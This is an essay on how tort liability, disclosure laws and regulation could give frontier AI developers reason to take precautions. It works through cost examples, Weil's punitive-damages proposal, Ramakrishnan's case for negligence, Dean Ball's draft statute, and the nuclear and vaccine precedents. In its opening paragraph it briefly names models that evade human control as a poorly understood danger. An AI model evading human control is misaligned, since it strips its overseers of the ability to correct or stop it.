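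Developers do not know everything about the risks of their models, though. Shavell found that a regulator can correct companies that underestimate a danger if it has information they lack. OpenAI's Chris Lehane described such a case in August 2025, when he argued that federal bodies could test models using classified information. There are also dangers that nobody yet understands well, such as models that evade human control. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks learning about such risks may be the most urgent task in governing AI.

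Victims often do not sue when a harm is hard to trace or affects many people slightly. If an attacker designs a pathogen with a model running on a private computer, investigators may never learn which model was used. Weil and Arnold expect that AI harms will generally be traceable to particular systems. The Hugging Face case partly supports them, but OpenAI itself revealed that its models were responsible. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) suggests raising damages to make up for cases in which the injurer escapes liability. If victims succeed in only a quarter of cases, courts would award four times the harm.

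Lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But it spends this money only after someone is harmed, whereas regulators cost money every year. This difference hardly matters for catastrophes. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on its duties under SB 53, which is tiny compared with the damage from a $1 billion accident.

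Shavell combined the ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit in one formula. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x) × h is as low as possible. A company that cares only about money will instead minimize x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue successfully and y is everything the company has to lose. If q is less than 1 or y is less than h, the company will tend to spend too little.

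### A precaution that only lawsuits make worthwhile

Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The expected harm falls from $100 million to $20 million, a saving of $80 million. A developer that would certainly have to pay for the harm buys the precaution, for an expected net gain of $30 million.

Without lawsuits, the developer would face only a disclosure law with a maximum penalty of $1 million. Buying the $50 million precaution would then save it at most $1 million in penalties, even if it had promised the precaution in its plan and the state was certain to catch it breaking the promise. If the plan never mentioned the precaution, buying it would save nothing in penalties. The developer would keep its $50 million and leave the public with the larger risk.

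This applies to a state with a complete liability shield, and California has no shield. SB 3444 would have provided a nearly complete one for the harms it covered, although a developer that broke its own plan could have lost the protection. Larger penalties would also change the result. Fines under the FRONTIER Act could reach $1 million a day for each violation, so a two-month violation could cost more than the precaution. But a developer without a licensed assessor could still avoid the fine by promising less.

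The example also assumes that victims are certain to win. If they would win only half the time, the precaution saves the developer $40 million in damages and no longer pays for itself. Under strict liability, it pays for itself only if the victims' chance of winning exceeds 62.5 per cent. Under negligence, in Shavell's model, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution saves it the full $100 million and a chance just above 50 per cent is enough. But the court has to recognize that the precaution was reasonable, which may be difficult with a new technology.

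Disclosure can give developers a reason to reduce risk even when they don't have to pay damages. A developer that publishes an alarming risk assessment may lose customers, staff or investors, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that bad publicity from lawsuits deters companies more than the damages do. Publicity works less well when the people at risk are not customers. Weil and Arnold give the example of climate change. Scientists have explained the danger for decades, but this has not given fossil fuel companies enough reason to cut emissions. Weil and Arnold think a price on carbon would have provided that reason, and that liability could do the same for AI.

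### A harm larger than the company

Suppose instead that a $200 million precaution cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. This reduces society's expected loss by $500 million. But a developer that can lose at most $100 billion reduces its own expected loss by only $50 million, so it will not spend $200 million on the precaution.

When a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, liability gives it too little reason to be careful. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) describes a power company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Because the company can lose only its assets, it may build a plant that is too dangerous and then spend too little on running it safely.

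The $100 billion figure matters a great deal, because the developer would buy the precaution if it had more than $400 billion to lose. Anthropic's reported valuation in May 2026 was $900 billion, over twice that amount. Shareholders would lose such a valuation in a collapse, so it can motivate them, but victims could not collect most of it because it rests on future profits that might disappear with the company. A disaster of this size might also ruin the developer even if nobody could sue, in which case the threat of lawsuits would add little incentive.

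The example so far assumes strict liability. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better when a company might go bankrupt. Under strict liability, a developer worth less than $1 trillion has no financial reason to prefer a release that risks $1 trillion of damage over a more profitable one that risks $5 trillion with the same probability. Under negligence, the developer can improve its chances of paying nothing by taking more care. In the example, this doubles the precaution's value to the developer from $50 million to $100 million, which is still less than its $200 million cost.

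Ramakrishnan's figures show both the advantage and its limit. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programs. The table adds up the costs under strict liability.

| Safety program | Price | Chance of disaster | Developer's price plus expected loss | Society's price plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
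| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic program, which is cheapest for it at $60 million. If a court applying negligence would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million and owes nothing after an accident, which leaves it better off than with the basic program. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive program, which is best for society, the developer is better off buying the basic one and risking a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programs, but on his figures the incentive is too small to make the developer choose the comprehensive one.

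Liability can even make a troubled company more reckless. A developer that has already caused a ruinous accident may spend years in court before it has to pay. Ramakrishnan warns that in the meantime it might race to build a more powerful model, since success could save the company and another disaster would cost it little more.

A rule requiring the precaution would work regardless of what the developer owned, as long as the regulator knew the precaution was worthwhile. Shavell found that using regulation and liability together is usually best. Regulation alone does just as well when the threat of lawsuits is very weak, and liability alone is best only when victims always sue and companies can always pay. With both, the regulator can often set a lower standard, because liability leads riskier companies to exceed it. The same developer could cause either of the accidents in these examples,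 so the finding supports using both. A disclosure law with a $1 million penalty would not by itself prevent either accident.

### The case against adding liability

Strict liability would make a developer pay for the harm its models cause, but the developer receives only part of the benefit they produce. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a request for code that most people would use innocently and a few would use to attack someone. If the developer must pay for every attack, it has a strong reason to refuse everyone. The public loses more from this caution as dangerous abilities spread. Once many models can find flaws in software, a new open model might help defenders much more than attackers, but a developer worried about lawsuits might never release it.

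The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer studied a general version of this problem, in which both courts and regulators make mistakes. They found that letting regulation override lawsuits can be efficient when an activity's social benefits exceed the harm that too little care might cause. This is a serious argument for limiting liability, but it concerns regulators who judge a company's precautions, and SB 3444 had no such regulator.

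Courts might also hold developers liable for harm they did not cause. An attacker may have used several models, a textbook and advice from a friend. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* describes AI's "black-box" problem, the difficulty of seeing what a system did and how. If judges and juries guess, their guesses can also do harm. Shavell notes that making a polluting factory pay for every cancer case in its area, including those with other causes, could close a factory worth keeping open.

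Insurance may not be available to cover the cost of liability. *The Social Insurance-Deterrence Dilemma* (1987), an article in the San Diego Law Review, explains that when insurers cannot estimate their losses, they raise prices, lower coverage limits, exclude certain risks and finally stop selling policies. The article attributes the uncertainty partly to new tort doctrines in American courts. A new liability rule for AI could have the same effect.

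Developers of open models are the hardest to insure, because they cannot control a model after it is downloaded and usually earn no money from downloads to pay for a policy. If they stopped publishing models, the public would lose free software and other benefits. Ramakrishnan points out that open models let outside researchers study how the technology works and can keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

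Finally, the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and recording risks. An engineer's memo listing the ways a safety filter might fail helps colleagues fix the filter, but a plaintiff's lawyer can also use it after an accident. A cautious company may therefore tell its engineers not to write such memos, or not to run the tests behind them. Ramakrishnan considers this "distinctively troubling" for AI because the public depends so heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. His warning is more credible because he supports liability. The problem he describes is also the best argument for shielding developers from liability, since they can speak more freely if they don't fear lawsuits.

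### Weil's and Ramakrishnan's answers

Gabriel Weil wants to make liability the center of AI policy. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replied to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who had described tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulators could take over. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, published in Noema magazine, Weil compared building frontier models to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), his plan had three parts: strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

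The punitive damages are meant to solve the judgment-proof problem. Courts cannot collect $1 trillion after a catastrophe, so Weil would have them collect part of it earlier, when a similar but smaller accident occurs. Suppose a worm written by a model does $200 million of damage, and experts estimate that one $1 trillion catastrophe will occur for every 1,000 such accidents. A developer with $100 billion could not pay the other $900 billion. The court would divide that $900 billion by 1,000 and order the developer to pay $900 million in punitive damages on top of the $200 million. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe as well as the accident.

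The arithmetic is simple, but nobody knows whether the odds are really 1 in 1,000. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post explaining the proposal, asks researchers to lay the groundwork for such calculations. Small errors in the odds would matter. If they were 1 in 100, the punitive award would be $9 billion, or 45 times the ordinary damages. The Supreme Court has said that few awards far above nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than carelessness.

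In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also agreed that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to punitive awards without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore base the award largely on how closely the two risks are linked, so that a developer gains most from precautions that reduce both. He wrote in a post for LawAI that liability does not deal well with catastrophes that come without a smaller accident first, and that courts could not hold a leading company responsible for harm that its rivals cause by rushing to catch up.

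Ramakrishnan rejects the argument Weil made in Rhode Island, that under negligence a developer could take every known precaution, cause a disaster and owe nothing. He replies that releasing a model nobody knows how to make safe can itself be careless. A court would be unlikely to question a driver's decision to take the scenic route, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but society has not accepted the risk of releasing an unpredictable AI agent. The reply is sound in principle, but it gives victims little certainty until a court has ruled that way.

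The two also disagree about how the law should account for models' benefits to the public. Weil would subsidize useful AI and keep strict liability for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the response to a request for the risky code, because the developer would receive the subsidy whether or not it refused. He argues that only a subsidy for that capability would help, and that legislators are unlikely to design thousands of such subsidies. He prefers negligence, which lets judges weigh benefits against risks and dismiss weak claims early.

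Ramakrishnan would still make some suits easier. If a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. The same rule could help the patients in the hospital example, since breaking into a hospital's network would be a crime if a person did it. The patients would still have to prove that this model caused their injuries.

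Weil and Arnold opposed giving up lawsuits in exchange for disclosure. Writing to the working group for themselves and not for LawAI, they argued that developers can already use good safety practice as evidence of reasonable care. They wrote that a shield from liability in return for light duties, such as publishing documents or using outside assessors, would be historically unusual and would give companies less reason to do anything the law did not list. They saw less danger of excessive litigation over catastrophes than over areas such as medical care, where patients are often harmed even when their doctors are competent.

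None of this fully answers the fear that lawsuits discourage honesty. A legal duty to publish helps, but a company may still avoid learning anything it would have to disclose. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could require extra damages if a developer failed to look for harm its models had done or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could also be personally liable for failing to hire those investigators. That would reach people who might otherwise escape liability if the company went bankrupt.

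In the end he doubts that such changes would be enough, and thinks independent experts or officials must have the power to check developers' work before harm occurs. His position has changed since 2024, when he wrote in The Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says they are emerging.

### How published plans help people sue

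In a negligence suit, a published risk assessment can show that the developer foresaw the harm, and safety frameworks can show which precautions the developer and its competitors thought necessary. The victims of the gas attack in Chicago, for example, could learn before filing suit whether other developers had promised to check every channel customers use to reach a model.

This can change what a developer does before an accident. In the earlier example of a $50 million precaution under strict liability, if victims without such documents won half the time, partly because they could not show what the model had done, the precaution would save the developer $40 million in damages, so the developer would not buy it. If published test results and incident reports raised the victims' chances to 75 per cent, the precaution would save $60 million, and the developer would buy it. The disclosure law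 would make the developer safer without setting a safety standard, but only because people could still sue.

Disclosure could also make insurance more useful. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance leads companies to take proper care if insurers can see how careful they are and set prices accordingly. If insurers cannot see this, a fully insured company may take less care than one with its own money at risk. An outside audit or evaluation would give an insurer much of the information it needs. Shavell (2005) adds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can keep companies with few assets out of the market, including some whose activity would benefit society. Weil and Arnold stress that insurance also depends on liability, because a company that nobody can sue has no reason to buy a policy.

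Lawsuits also uncover things that no disclosure law covers. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model before Google's. SB 53 would not clearly require a company to publish that. Ramakrishnan cites a study that found private lawyers' investigations helped to start some car recalls. But a settlement can cut this process short. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases.

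*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) criticized many AI labs for revealing too little about their safety measures, testing and governance. Existing laws only partly fix this for plaintiffs. Companies can black out trade secrets, make vague promises and, in California, report incidents to the state confidentially. Victims may also struggle to find an expert who will explain the documents to a jury. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work for the developers and depend on them for access to models. A published report from an outside evaluator, as Massachusetts has proposed, could partly make up for the lack of an expert.

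### Dean Ball's draft statute

A company can support disclosure as its main duty without asking for a liability shield. One possible model is the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a federal bill drafted by the policy writer Dean Ball (2025). It would require disclosure, leave injury suits to the common law and temporarily stop states from adding certain rules. In its opening findings, Ball wrote that tort law is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to govern a fast-changing technology. Ball has since moved to OpenAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

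The draft would require developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in three years to publish a safety framework stating when they would stop training or releasing a model, how outsiders could reproduce their tests and which executives were responsible. If children might use their products, developers with 25 million monthly users would also have to publish a document describing how their models should behave, including which rules users cannot override. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these duties as it does the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The draft does not require outside audits.

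In a lawsuit, a court "should consider" how the developer released the model and who had "material control" over it when the harm occurred. Material control means the technical ability and the legal right to change how the system operates. In the Chicago example, the developer ran the unprotected channel itself, which would count in the victims' favor. Their case would be weaker if the extremist had downloaded an open model and run it at home. Neither fact would settle the case, because Ball specified that the clause creates no new claim, defense or presumption and does not change who has to prove what.

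The clause gives open developers some of the protection they want without excusing carelessness. It may not add much, since a judge could already consider who controlled a model. Victims would probably gain more from the published frameworks, which would show how a developer decided its safeguards were good enough.

Companies would benefit from Ball's proposed three-year ban on new state duties for developers concerning pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The ban would cover only rules on how developers build, test and release models, and would leave general laws such as negligence in force. A strict liability statute like Rhode Island's would probably survive because it falls outside those four areas, but SB 53's disclosure duties probably would not. The FRONTIER Act later defined the state rules it would block in nearly the same words as Ball's proposal, but its ban would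 not end after three years.

Under Ball's draft, the $50 million precaution would still be worth buying, because the developer would still expect lawsuits. The draft would do much less about the $1 trillion harm. The developer would have to say when it would stop, but nobody would check whether those limits were safe, and the developer could lose no more than it owned.

### Nuclear power and vaccines

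Congress has limited liability in other industries that it wanted to keep in business. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear plant operators must pay after an accident. Each operator has to buy private insurance, and if that runs out, all of them contribute to a common fund. In accidents that regulators classify as extraordinary, operators also give up the defense that they were not at fault. Victims can therefore collect more than a small power company could pay, and every operator has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants.

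In 1986 Congress gave vaccine makers partial protection after lawsuits had driven some of them out of the market. A tax on each dose funds compensation for people with recognized injuries, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that the protection revived the market, as research flourished, new vaccines won approval and prices partly stabilized. This is good evidence that liability can suppress a product whose benefits go far beyond the buyer, as a vaccine's do when it stops a disease from spreading. Frontier developers can make a similar argument about models that find software flaws or new drugs.

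But neither nuclear operators nor vaccine makers won liability protection by publishing a safety plan. Federal regulators license nuclear plants before they operate and vaccines before companies sell them, and the laws that protect these industries give victims another source of money. SB 3444 had no licensing, insurance requirement or compensation fund. A closer copy of the nuclear law would limit what frontier developers owe only if they insured themselves, contributed to a shared fund and passed a safety review before release.
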